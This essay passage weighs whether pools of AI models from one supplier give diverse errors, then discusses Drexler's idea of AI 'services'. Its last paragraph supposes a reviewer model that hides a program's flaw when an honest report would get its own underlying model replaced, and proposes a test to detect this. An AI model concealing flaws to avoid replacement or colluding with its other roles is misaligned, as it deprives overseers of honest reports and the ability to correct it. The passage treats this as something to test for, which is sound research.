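A price ladder therefore probably gives less diversity than a pool from several suppliers, but the difference may be small. The models on a ladder at least differ in size. A pool of every supplier's best model contains only highly accurate models, and Kim and colleagues found that such models make the most similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But their measure of similarity has a lower maximum when one program fails many more tests than the other, which may make strong models look more distinctive than they are. Comparing a ladder with a mixed pool of equal accuracy would give better evidence than any of the figures above, but none of these studies did so.

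### When a role would not be a service

A role on a shared model easily counts as a service in Drexler's sense because it does a task for a client. This is true even if different roles make the same mistakes. For example, a reviewer that misses the same bugs as the programmer still provides a service, though a bad one.

Finding that AI systems as a whole tend to survive and acquire resources would not be enough either, because Drexler expects this even if no system plans it. Useful products stay in use, and their owners buy more chips to run them. He compares such tendencies to those of an economy or an ecosystem, which can look purposeful without having a will.

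Evidence that one model's roles are not separate services would have to show a role working toward an aim that none of its clients had set, especially an aim it shared with other roles. A company could test for this by giving a reviewer the same flawed program in two situations. In the first, reporting the flaw would only delay the release. In the second, the reviewer would also have read that a bad report would lead the company to replace the model that both wrote the program and is reviewing it. If the reviewer reported the flaw in the first situation but regularly kept quiet in the second, it would no longer be working only for the client. If a reviewer from another supplier reported the flaw both times, the programmer and the first reviewer would look more like two parts of one agent than two services.
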